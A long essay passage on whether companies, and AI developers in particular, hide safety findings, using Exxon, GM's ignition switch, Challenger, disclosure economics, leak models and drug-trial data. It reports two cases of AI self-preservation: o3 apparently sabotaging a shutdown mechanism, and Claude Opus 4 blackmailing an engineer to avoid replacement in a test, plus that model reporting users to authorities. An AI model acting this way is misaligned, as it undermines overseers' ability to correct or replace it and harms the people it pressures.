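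Exxon's scientists were evidently good at this work, but nobody in 1982 could know that their forecasts would prove right, and the briefing gave a wide range. The accuracy figures are therefore weaker evidence of what executives knew than the memos are. The figures still make the company's later statements harder to defend. In 2000 Lee Raymond, its chief executive, wrote that people did not understand the climate well enough to make "reasonable predictions". Exxon's scientists had been publishing predictions since 1985, and these agreed with what scientists elsewhere expected.

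### ExxonMobil's answers

ExxonMobil says that it has researched and discussed climate risk openly for nearly forty years, and that its accusers picked out the worst statements. It argues that its researchers had the same understanding as scientists elsewhere. Supran and Oreskes agree that the company did not suppress climate science and conclude that it contributed to it, but they accuse the company of misleading people who were not scientists.

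The company has also dismissed Supran and Oreskes as activists. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the 2017 study, and both researchers have since advised on lawsuits against oil companies. These are good reasons to check their ratings of the documents, and readers can do so because the two published the quotations behind every rating.

A stronger objection is that Supran and Oreskes treated Exxon and Mobil as one company. Before the merger, the advertorials in their study came from Mobil, while most of the memos came from Exxon, and a memo by an Exxon scientist cannot show that Mobil was insincere. Supran and Oreskes replied in *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public. The objection weakens the comparison for the 1990s, but it does not excuse "Unsettled Science" or Raymond's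 statement, because by 2000 the merged company employed Exxon's scientists and owned Exxon's files.

ExxonMobil won the one case that reached trial in New York. The state's attorney general had sued under the Martin Act, a securities law, alleging that the company told investors it planned for one future cost of carbon emissions while using a lower one internally. In December 2019 the judge, Barry Ostrager, ruled that the state had not proved that ExxonMobil misled investors. He said the case was about securities fraud, not climate change. The ruling is good evidence against the claim that the company deceived its shareholders in its accounts, but it did not address the advertorials.

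Publishing its research openly did not stop the company from misleading the public. Anyone could have read Kheshgi's papers in a university library, but few voters or politicians did, and the company told them in the newspaper that the question was still open. This selective emphasis is soft suppression, because it keeps people from using a finding that is technically available to them. A long list of published safety papers therefore cannot show that an oil or AI company is candid with the public.

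The Exxon record supports only part of the case for expecting softening. As that case predicts, the company hid little of its science. But it softened its findings according to a plan that staff had written down, so it would be wrong to assume that companies that soften their findings mean no harm.

### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors lost track of a danger that some of its own engineers had noticed. In the early 2000s it began selling small cars, among them the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy bunch of keys or a jolt could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM announced a recall in February 2014, although by its own account its engineers had noticed a weak switch in 2001,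 while developing the Ion.

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. Valukas (2014) told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and gathered over 41 million documents. He was not wholly independent, because he was chairman of Jenner & Block, a law firm that already worked for GM.

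A single GM engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, approved an ignition switch that fell far below the company's own specification. The cars stalled on the road, and GM's engineers knew why, but they classed the stalls as a matter of "customer convenience", according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*. They reasoned that a stall was annoying but that the driver could still steer and brake. Valukas found that the engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key also disabled the airbags.

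US law gives a car maker five working days to notify the regulator once it has found a safety defect. An inconvenience has no such deadline, and a company may decide that fixing it costs too much. Because GM had classified the problem as an inconvenience, its staff debated in one committee after another whether each possible repair was worth the money, and nobody had to hide a safety defect.

In February 2005, GM sent its dealers a notice warning that drivers could switch off the ignition by accident and that the car might stall (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). GM identified the weak switch as the cause in the notice and asked dealers to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key chains. It did not send the notice to customers. Even a driver whose dealer passed on the advice would not have learned that her airbags might fail, because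 the people who wrote the notice didn't know.

The next day, engineers presented two "best solutions" to a committee that reviewed changes to cars already in production. Neither involved a better switch. GM had chosen committee members who worked on many different parts of the vehicle so that they could see whether a fault in one system affected another, but they missed the airbag problem. GM eventually adopted a cheap interim measure, a key with a small hole instead of a wide slot, so that a key ring would pull on it less.

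DeGiorgio then fixed the switch, discussing a stronger spring and plunger with Delphi, the supplier, in late 2005 and approving the new design in April 2006, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. But he kept the old part number. Engineers use part numbers to tell whether two parts are the same, so anyone who looked up the switch would conclude that GM had never changed it.

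This omission misled GM's investigators for years. By 2007 staff had noticed that airbags were failing to inflate in Cobalts. One investigator suspected the ignition and saw that the failures stopped after the 2007 model year. He wondered whether someone had changed the switch, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), but in 2009 DeGiorgio told GM that he had not changed it, and he later repeated the denial under oath. The investigators were looking for a difference between the older and newer cars, but their records showed the same switch in both.

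It is still unclear why DeGiorgio kept the part number. Fortune (2014) presents the change as secret and says he knew it broke engineering standards. DeGiorgio says he does not remember authorising it. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that other engineers had received emails about the new part, which suggests that he made little effort to hide it at the time. Whether or not he meant to hide the change, the missing record in the parts database concealed it as effectively as an order to keep quiet would have.

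By 2011 GM knew of a pattern of airbag failures and knew that the switch might be to blame. Its outside lawyers were warning of punitive damages, but the investigation still made little progress. In 2013 an expert working for a crash victim's lawyer took old and new switches apart and compared them, and GM's staff finally understood that somebody had changed the part. GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

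### Nods, salutes and forbidden words

Valukas blamed much of the delay on habits that GM's own staff had names for. In the "GM nod", everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan and then does nothing. In the "GM salute", people cross their arms and point at others. Valukas wrote that the switch had passed through an "astonishing number" of committees, yet he could not work out who had made the decisions, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. He also found pressure to keep costs down and a reluctance to report problems to senior managers or put safety concerns in writing, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*.

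Some of that reluctance came from training. NHTSA (2014), the US car safety regulator, criticised GM for training materials that explicitly discouraged employees from using words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety related". Justice Counts, a law firm's site, lists other words from the same materials, including "bad", "serious", "Hindenburg", "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus".

Companies have a legitimate reason to discourage the more colourful terms, because a jury may one day read an engineer's joke or exaggeration about a "rolling sarcophagus" as a considered judgement. But "defect" is the legal term that triggers the duty to report, so a company that teaches its engineers to avoid the word makes it harder for them to tell their managers that the duty applies. The slides date from 2008, several years after engineers had classed the stalls as an inconvenience, so they probably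 did not cause that mistake, but they would have made it harder to correct.

### Whether General Motors also concealed the defect

When GM received the Valukas report in June 2014, it announced that Valukas had found no conspiracy or cover-up, that 15 employees had left the company, and that it had disciplined five more (*GM Receives Extremely 'Thorough,' 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Valukas Report*, 2014). The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, disputed Valukas's finding in *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014). It accused him of building a corporate defence against criminal charges and of repeatedly leaving out evidence that GM's most senior managers considered stalling a safety defect. If the group is right, managers had reason to distrust the label "customer convenience".

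GM later admitted more than Valukas had found. In September 2015 federal prosecutors charged it with wire fraud and with a scheme to conceal the defect from the regulator, but agreed to defer the case in return for $900 million and an independent monitor. GM admitted that from spring 2012 to about February 2014 it had failed to disclose a potentially lethal defect to the regulator and the public, according to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture* (2015).

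From about 2004 to 2011, the finding was mostly lost because information about the stalls, the airbag failures and the redesigned part was held in different places and nobody connected it. By 2012 enough people had made the connection, but GM still did not disclose it. NHTSA found that a GM team met on 17 December 2013, when the defect was clear, but did not agree to report it. The team did not meet again until 31 January 2014. This supports the argument that long delays can turn into concealment.

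GM had already paid $35 million in 2014, the maximum the regulator could fine it for reporting the defect late. On the day prosecutors announced their agreement, GM also set aside $575 million to settle most of the civil lawsuits, according to Juneau Empire's *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal*. Prosecutors charged no employees that day.

Death counts vary widely. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by September 2015, the Juneau Empire gave at least 169, and Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) later gave 124 deaths and 275 injuries. Years after a crash, investigators often cannot tell whether the switch had slipped or whether an airbag would have saved the driver. Much of the harm came while GM's staff did not yet understand the defect, which is a reason to doubt that lost findings are less dangerous than hidden ones.

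### Structural secrecy

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organisation can lose a warning in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its seven crew, because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold. Engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights, and many people concluded that NASA's managers had known the danger and broken the rules to keep to their schedule.

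Vaughan concluded that the managers had largely followed the rules. Each time a shuttle came back safely with damaged seals, the engineers had more reason to treat the damage as acceptable, and they reported it that way. Managers shortened the evidence for each higher level of review, so the people at the top got the conclusion without most of the doubts. She used the term structural secrecy for the way an organisation's structure, handling of information and relations with regulators make a danger harder to understand, even when nobody is hiding it.

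In her account, specialists understand their own system but may not know how a fault in it affects another. People receive more reports than they can read, so they rely on labels and summaries. Regulators depend on the company for data and often don't know enough to ask for the right data.

All of these appeared at GM. The engineers who worked on the stalls did not know how the airbags worked. Committees trusted the label "customer convenience", and investigators trusted the part number. In 2007 and again in 2010, NHTSA reviewed airbag failures in Cobalts and decided that it lacked the data to open a formal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2014). Valukas also found that GM's own databases held information that could have linked the airbag failures to the switch, and that people outside GM had made the connection as early as 2007.

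Structural secrecy also explains how top executives could have been ignorant without trying to be. Valukas concluded that Mary Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, and other senior officials had known few details about the switches. A board would like its own law firm to reach that conclusion, so it needs independent evidence. Valukas had copies of top executives' hard drives, and federal prosecutors, who had strong reason to look for guilty individuals, charged only the company when they settled. Their decision is consistent with ignorance at the top, though prosecutors also drop cases that they believe but cannot prove.

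The idea fits other parts of the GM story badly. Structure did not make DeGiorgio keep the old part number or deny the change, and it cannot excuse GM's admitted silence from 2012 onward. Cost also mattered from the start. If structure alone were at work, GM's committees should have lost reassuring findings about as often as alarming ones, and should sometimes have treated a trivial fault as an emergency. The error Valukas described was the cheaper one for GM, and pressure to save money made people less likely to question it. Vaughan allowed for such pressure, since she thought budgets and schedules shape what people come to regard as normal, without anyone having to make a corrupt choice.

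Structural secrecy explains very little of what happened at Exxon. Black spoke to the Management Committee directly, and managers read the 1982 briefing, so the information reached the top. The company then told the public something else. Its research and public relations staff worked separately, but the communications plan for 1988–89 shows that the company intended their messages to differ.

The difference affects which remedies would work. Heavier penalties for lying might well have changed what Exxon and Mobil told newspaper readers, but they would have done little at GM in 2005, because the engineers believed what they wrote. GM needed someone with the authority to gather evidence from several departments and the duty to ask what a stall did to the rest of the car. An AI developer would need such a person if one team tested its models, another logged their misbehaviour and a third wrote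 the system card.

Executives share the blame when the structure fails, because they decide how many committees a company has and whether anyone can overrule those committees. After the recall, GM promised to act on all of Valukas's recommendations, and NHTSA ordered the company to meet regularly with the agency for three years.

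## The case that AI developers cannot keep findings secret

At least ten people knew about tumours in the Saranac mice, but the figures went unpublished for decades. Anyone who argues that AI developers could not keep findings secret in the same way has to explain what has changed.

On this view, AI developers will find it harder to keep findings secret than asbestos companies did. Asbestos executives had little reason to fear for their own lungs, but a researcher who believes that a model could cause a catastrophe fears for herself and her children, and a bonus does little to make up for that. If her managers ignore her, a rival will probably hire her, and she will know what to look for in its models. Many of her colleagues came from universities, where results count for little until they are published. Reporters also follow the industry closely, as the Axios report on unreleased systems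 showed.

Outside testers may matter even more. Repeating the Saranac experiments took a laboratory full of mice, but anyone with an account can try hundreds of prompts on a released chatbot in an afternoon. In May 2025 OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page describing how it tests its models. Within days Palisade Research, an outside firm, announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, reports both events. If OpenAI's staff had seen the same behaviour and kept quiet, Palisade's announcement would soon have made it public anyway.

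The best-known statements that big secrets come out concern bureaucracies and conspiracies, not AI. The philosopher Brian Keeley wrote in 1999 that anyone who thinks "an explosive secret could be closeted for any length of time" misunderstands modern bureaucracies. In 2019 Karen Douglas and colleagues, reviewing research on conspiracy theories, wrote that conspiracies "tend to fail" because it is hard to keep people quiet. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) quotes both to disagree with them.

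AI developers make a milder claim. Before Anthropic launched its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, Michael Gerstenhaber, who led its AI platform product, told Goldman that the company shared its safety standards to put pressure on all the labs, in a "race to the top". That is a reason to want to disclose, but a company can change its mind. The stronger claim, that a developer could not hide a serious finding even if it tried, rests on two arguments, one about silence and one about leaks.

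### Silence as an admission

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that buyers can force a company to reveal bad news simply by being suspicious. Suppose every AI model has a safety score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely. Each developer knows its model's score and can prove it at no cost, and customers pay according to how safe they expect a model to be.

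If nobody publishes, customers will assume that each model scores 0.5, the average. Every developer with a higher score then gains by publishing. Once they do, the silent developers average only 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 publishes too. The silent group's average falls to 0.125, and this repeats until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains it with students who choose whether to show employers their grades, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes the best firm disclosing first and the second best following.

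The argument works without a whistleblower, regulator or honest executive, but only under strong assumptions. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), disclosure must be costless and the audience must know that the firm has the information. AI developers often don't meet the first condition, since details of a monitoring system can help attackers. The paper also assumes that whatever a firm publishes is true, perhaps because of an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit. That assumption is weakest for a model that only the developer's staff can use.

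*Silence is Safest* argues that a firm may also stay quiet because it doesn't know what its audience wants to hear. For example, a sharp rise in a model's hacking ability might please a customer who sells security software but alarm a regulator.

### Whether anyone ran the test

The most important condition here is that the audience knows the firm has a result. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers are reluctant to release even information that contains no trade secrets and would affect only the share price. His explanation is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, and a manager with no news cannot prove it.

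Suppose that each developer has tested its model with probability p, and that customers know p but not which developers ran the test. A developer that has a result publishes it if the score is above some cut-off, x, and otherwise says nothing. The silent developers are then of two kinds. A share 1 − p never tested, and their models average 0.5. A share px tested and got a score below x, and their models average x/2. The average safety of the whole silent group is therefore

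((1 − p)/2 + px²/2) / ((1 − p) + px).

A developer whose score is exactly x must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so x has to equal this average. Rearranging gives

(p/2)x² + (1 − p)x − (1 − p)/2 = 0.

| Chance that a developer has tested (p) | Developers stay silent below (x) | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
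| 0.6 | 0.39 | 37% |

Unravelling is complete when every developer has tested. If one in ten has not, the others can hide roughly the worst quarter of results. Customers know that about two thirds of the silent developers are hiding something, but they can't tell which. They treat a silent developer with a score of 0.05 as if it had scored 0.24, because the developers that never tested raise the silent group's average. Smith proves that, for any continuous spread of scores, there is exactly one cut-off below which firms stay silent, that it is always below the average score, and that it rises as more firms lack information.

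An AI developer usually decides line by line what goes into a long system card, so p differs from test to test. If every rival reports a standard benchmark, p is close to 1 and readers will notice if the result is missing. If staff invented a test last month for a model that only they can use, outsiders can't tell whether the test exists. Readers' suspicion therefore puts the most pressure on developers to disclose the findings that were already hardest to hide.

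Companies can also give other reasons for silence. Goldman reports that OpenAI released its GPT-4.1 model in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a "frontier" model and did not need one. That may well have been true, but a developer with a bad result could give the same reason.

### Reasons not to look

Unravelling applies to companies that already have a result, but disclosure rules also affect whether they get one. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that the freedom to stay silent gives people too much incentive to gather information before a sale, because they can use good news and withhold the rest. He favoured making sellers disclose what they know.

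*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a firm that can pay to learn how much harm its product does. If the law makes firms publish whatever they learn, they can no longer hide bad results, so testing is worth less to them and fewer will do it. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that liability for nondisclosure, which drug and tobacco companies have faced in court, also discourages testing. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes how a seller can escape such liability either by disclosing the information whenever it has any or by not acquiring it.

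Suppose a developer cares only about the safety score outsiders give its model. If the law requires it to publish every test result, and outsiders trust the law to work, they will give an untested model 0.5. A tested model will also get 0.5 on average, so the developer gains nothing by paying for a test. Now suppose the developer can legally stay silent and p is 0.6. An untested model gets 0.39, but a developer that tests gets 0.58 on average because it can publish a high score and hide a low one. It now has a good reason to test, but only because it can suppress the result.

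Polinsky and Shavell's model is less extreme, because a firm that knows its risk can choose a better price, so testing has some value to the firm even when it must publish the results. Real developers also test so that they can fix faults, and they would keep doing so under any law. A disclosure rule would probably not stop them from testing a model for hacking ability, but it could easily deter them from running an optional study that no customer had asked for and that might embarrass them.

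Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. They write that compulsory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could control how much testing firms did. Regulators have only partial control. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers must test fire resistance for 30 minutes but no longer. An AI developer under similar rules could run every test on the list, publish the results, and still know nothing about a danger that the regulator hadn't thought of.

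If a company had to pay for all the harm it causes, however careful it was, there would be no difference between the two rules, because customers who expect full compensation have no reason to care about the risk. But no AI company could compensate the victims of the catastrophes that worry its staff most.

### How long a secret lasts

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) tries to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, would need far too many people to stay quiet. He assumed that the conspirators want to keep the secret, that each has the same small chance of leaking it in any year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough to expose it.

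If N people know, and each has a chance r of leaking in a year, the chance that they all stay quiet for that year is (1 − r)^N. Grimes gives the probability L that the secret is out after t years as

L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − r)^N)).

Grimes estimated r from three scandals that insiders exposed. Edward Snowden revealed the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) after about six years. The US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, for about 25 years before Peter Buxtun's warnings reached the public. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI after about six years. Grimes assumed that by the time each scandal became public, the chance of exposure had reached at least one half.

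To favor the conspirators, he counted whole workforces as knowing the secret, including all 30,000 NSA staff. The estimated rate was 4.09 leaks per million people per year for the NSA, about the same for Tuskegee, and 245 for the FBI. He used the NSA rate because it was the lowest.

The table applies his formula to groups of 100 and 1,000 people. The last row multiplies his lowest rate by 1,000 to illustrate what a very leaky company might look like. Nobody has measured such a rate at an AI developer.

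| Leaks per million people per year | 100 people, 1 year | 100 people, 5 years | 1,000 people, 1 year | 1,000 people, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.09 (Grimes's lowest estimate) | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 245 (his highest) | 2.4% | 11% | 20% | 66% |
| 4,090 (illustration) | 29% | 81% | 63% | 99% |

At the leak rate Grimes preferred, 1,000 people have a 98% chance of keeping a secret for five years. He nevertheless wrote that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable, which makes sense only by the strict standard he set, a 5% risk of exposure. An executive deciding whether to bury a finding might accept that risk. The model therefore gives little support to the view that AI developers can't keep secrets, unless their staff leak far more readily than the people in his three cases. That is possible, given what some AI staff believe is at stake, but it is an assumption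 that the model doesn't test.

The formula also understates the risk for large groups with high leak rates. It uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks per year, so that average can never exceed one. For 1,000 people at the illustrative rate r, the chance that somebody talks in the first year is 1 − (1 − r)^N, or 98%, but the formula gives 63%. At Grimes's own low rate, the two methods agree almost exactly.

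Grimes later corrected a different mistake. Within a week of publication, critics were discussing a "basic mathematical flaw" in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), on the journal's website. He had used the formula for a group of constant size even where the group shrinks as its members die. In one example, with 5,000 people and an average age of 40, the chance that the secret was out rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell, as if people could forget a scandal they had read about. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the fixed yearly risk with one that adds up over time as the group changes:

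L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt), where φ(t) = 1 − (1 − r)^N(t), and the integral runs from 0 to t.

The corrected curve never falls. The results for groups of constant size did not change, and these include the figures in the table.

### Leaks that come together, and leaks nobody believes

Hagen mainly objects to the evidence. Grimes took his leak rates from three secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that never did, so his sample probably makes secrets look more likely to leak than they are. He also counted whole workforces as knowing the secret, which makes leaks look less likely. If only 300 NSA staff had known enough to expose the programme, the leak rate would be about 100 times higher than Grimes's figure. Grimes thought his generous assumptions outweighed any bias in the sample. He may be right, but nobody knows the size of either error.

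The model also assumes that each person decides independently, as Grimes's later *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* makes explicit. But colleagues' decisions are linked, because they have similar contracts, hear the same reassurances from managers and see what happens to the first person who complains. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the entire staff will keep quiet, perhaps because they all accept a reassuring label like GM's "customer convenience". The secret then has at least a one-in-three chance of lasting, whether 100 people know or 100,000. The same links can also make a secret come out quickly, if one resignation persuades a dozen others to talk.

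Leaks also do not always bring a secret to public attention. In 2006, seven years before Snowden, a technician named Mark Klein alleged that AT&T was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Congress got involved, Hagen writes, but not much happened. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward, and few people outside conspiracy circles paid attention. Snowden, by contrast, had documents to support his claims. In the Tuskegee case, a group that included a Public Health Service employee sent an editorial denouncing the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but it had no effect. The researchers had even published articles about the study in medical journals.

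An employee of an AI developer who describes an unreleased model's behaviour faces much the same difficulty. Without logs, she is asking the public to believe her over a company that can say she misunderstood a test. Copying the logs may break her contract, and Snowden's exile after he copied secret files is a discouraging example.

Hagen adds, following the philosopher David Coady, that many secrets only have to last until they have served their purpose. An AI developer might want to keep a finding secret only through a product launch or a funding round. Even at the illustrative rate, 100 people would have about an 85% chance of keeping a secret for six months. I think this is the most serious weakness in the argument from leaks, because a warning that comes out after the release may be too late for the people it would have helped.

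### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic published a finding about as embarrassing as any in the industry up to then, without waiting for a leak. The 120-page system card it released with Claude Opus 4 included a test involving a fictional company. Testers gave the model access to company emails that implied a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. They also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its situation. Goldman reports that the model frequently threatened to expose the affair if the engineer went ahead with the replacement.

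The testers had designed the scenario to make the model choose between accepting the shutdown and manipulating somebody. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would do this in an office, but it does show that the model could resort to blackmail in those conditions. Anthropic launched Opus 4 with stricter safety protocols than any of its earlier models. Because its own testers had built the scenario, the company could probably have left the episode out of the system card without contradicting anything the public had seen.

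Headlines said that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". Anthropic also drew a backlash on social media over another test, in which the model reported its users to the authorities for apparently unethical conduct. Some critics said the results made them distrust the model and the company. Goldman praised Anthropic's openness but thought the reaction might lead other developers to share less. Google had published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and an AI governance expert had called the card "meager".

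Under Dye's theory, a company with a result this bad would have kept quiet. Smith acknowledges that managers disclose bad news more often than such models can explain, and suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for delay. Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, so a reputation for candour matters more to it than to most of its rivals. The finding also did less damage than it might have, because nobody had been hurt and the test could pass for evidence of thoroughness. A discovery that customers were already being harmed would be a harder test of the same disclosure policy.

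Polinsky and Shavell gave each firm in their model a different product, so that one firm's disclosure would reveal nothing about another's product. AI models are much more alike. After Anthropic's report, any journalist could ask a rival whether it had run a similar scenario, and a rival that had could no longer assume that outsiders hadn't thought of the test. A rival that hadn't run it could truthfully say so, and now had a new reason not to run it.

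## How often companies hide findings, beyond the famous cases

The histories of asbestos, tobacco, Exxon and General Motors are good evidence of how companies suppress findings, but almost no evidence of how often they do it. Historians know about these cases because somebody exposed them, and chose to write about them because the harm was enormous. They seldom write books about companies that find a fault, tell their customers and fix it.

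Suppose 1,000 companies each discover that one of their products is dangerous. In one scenario, 60 hide the discovery and half of those get caught. In another, 600 hide it and one in twenty gets caught. The public learns of 30 cover-ups either way, so a historian could study all 30 carefully and still not know whether 6% or 60% of companies hide such discoveries. Finding that all 30 had a strong financial motive wouldn't help, because in the first scenario 940 companies had the same motive and disclosed the danger.

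Statisticians call this selection on the outcome. To avoid it, a researcher needs either a complete list of findings, including those companies would rather not disclose, or an estimate of how many cover-ups go undetected. Complete lists exist for drug trials, and rough estimates exist for financial fraud.

### Antidepressant trials

An American drug maker must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it plans to use in an application to sell a drug. It must state in advance how it will measure success and submit the raw data afterwards, so the FDA has the results of failed trials as well as successful ones.

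*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the journal articles available to doctors. The researchers searched medical databases for each trial. If they found nothing, they wrote to the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter, before counting the trial as unpublished.

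| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as a success despite the verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them apparently successful. The FDA judged that only 38 of the 74 trials had succeeded. The articles made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did.

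The 11 recast trials are a clear example of reframing. In each, the drug had failed on the measure the company had named in advance, and the article emphasized another measure on which the drug had done well. Nine of the articles left out the original measure, and the other two played it down.

The 22 unpublished trials are harder to interpret. They were nearly as large as the published ones, so size does not explain why they did not appear in journals. But editors favor positive results, and Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the papers or editors had rejected them. The companies also gave the regulator every result, though the doctors who prescribed the drugs did not see the unpublished ones.

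A failed trial also differs from a discovery that a drug hurts people. There is less evidence on how companies report harms, but it suggests a similar pattern. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) mention their earlier work on the older antidepressants, which found that published reports of serious side effects were often incomplete and did not match the FDA's information.

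A stricter count makes the record look worse. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to the original 74. Of the 52 trials that the FDA had not judged positive, 27 went unpublished and ten were published as positive. Five more were published with their results unaltered but with a summary that called the treatment effective. Only ten of the 52, or 19%, were published without either kind of distortion.

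The newer drugs did better. For four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, the 2022 study found 15 trials without a positive result. Companies reported seven of them plainly and left six unpublished. They combined the other two in a single article that led with a favourable analysis. The share reported plainly had risen to 47%, from 11% for the older drugs. (The 2022 study counts four plain reports out of 37 for the older group, where the 2008 paper has three out of 36.)

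In between, medical journals had begun to refuse trials that companies hadn't registered in advance, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory and called for a public database of results. The researchers think these rules played a major part, though they say lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough on their own. Enforcement was weak, and more than $5 billion in accrued fines went uncollected.

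Five of the six unpublished trials of newer drugs were of one drug, vilazodone. Every trial of the two newest drugs appeared in a journal with its result stated correctly. Manufacturers under the same law behaved very differently, so an industry average may be a poor guide to any one company.

### The frauds that Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed

Nobody keeps a register of cover-ups. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, by the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), uses a historical accident to estimate how many go undetected.

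In late 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, soon collapsed too. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American public companies, which now had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to examine the books closely, and journalists and investors were searching the same companies for similar fraud. Other companies came under less suspicion.

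Dyck and colleagues made two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than anyone else's. The second is that after the collapse, all the frauds at those clients came out. It follows that

share of frauds caught in normal times = (rate of exposed fraud at other companies) ÷ (rate of exposed fraud at Andersen's former clients).

If investigators expose fraud at 3% of former clients but only 1% of other companies, then normal scrutiny catches a third of frauds.

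They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million, and counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They estimated that normal scrutiny caught 29% of the frauds that auditors detect and 52% of those that led to enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Their best overall estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came out, so the true figure should be about three times that, or 10% (7% to 14%).

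The evidence supports the first assumption fairly well. On eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies. From 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded, investigators caught fraud at them about as often as at other companies.

The second assumption is almost certainly false, since some frauds must have survived even this scrutiny, so the true detection rate would be lower than 33%. But 33% could also be too low, because nervous new auditors might have demanded corrections that calmer ones would have let pass, which would make ordinary auditors look worse at detecting fraud than they are. The estimate has also varied considerably with the analysis. A 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales put detection at one quarter and the share of companies engaged in fraud at one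 in seven.

These are alleged frauds that companies settled without a court ruling on intent, and most concern money. The cases most like a suppressed safety finding are those in which a company failed to disclose something. Shareholders of the auction house Sotheby's, for example, sued it for not disclosing that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival Christie's. Dyck and colleagues doubt that the scrutiny after Enron uncovered all such cases, because a new auditor checks the accounts and may never come across a price-fixing deal. Companies that keep quiet about a danger may therefore escape detection more often than those that falsify their books, at least until the danger injures people who can sue.

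### Who exposes fraud

An earlier study by the same economists, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It used about 800 news articles on each case to identify who had set off the exposure. In 64 cases it was the company's own board or managers, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis.

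Outsiders and individual employees exposed the other 152. Employees exposed the most, with 26 cases, or 17%. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 22, financial analysts 21, journalists 20, and industry regulators and other government bodies 20. Auditors, whose job is to check the accounts, exposed 16, and the SEC exposed ten.

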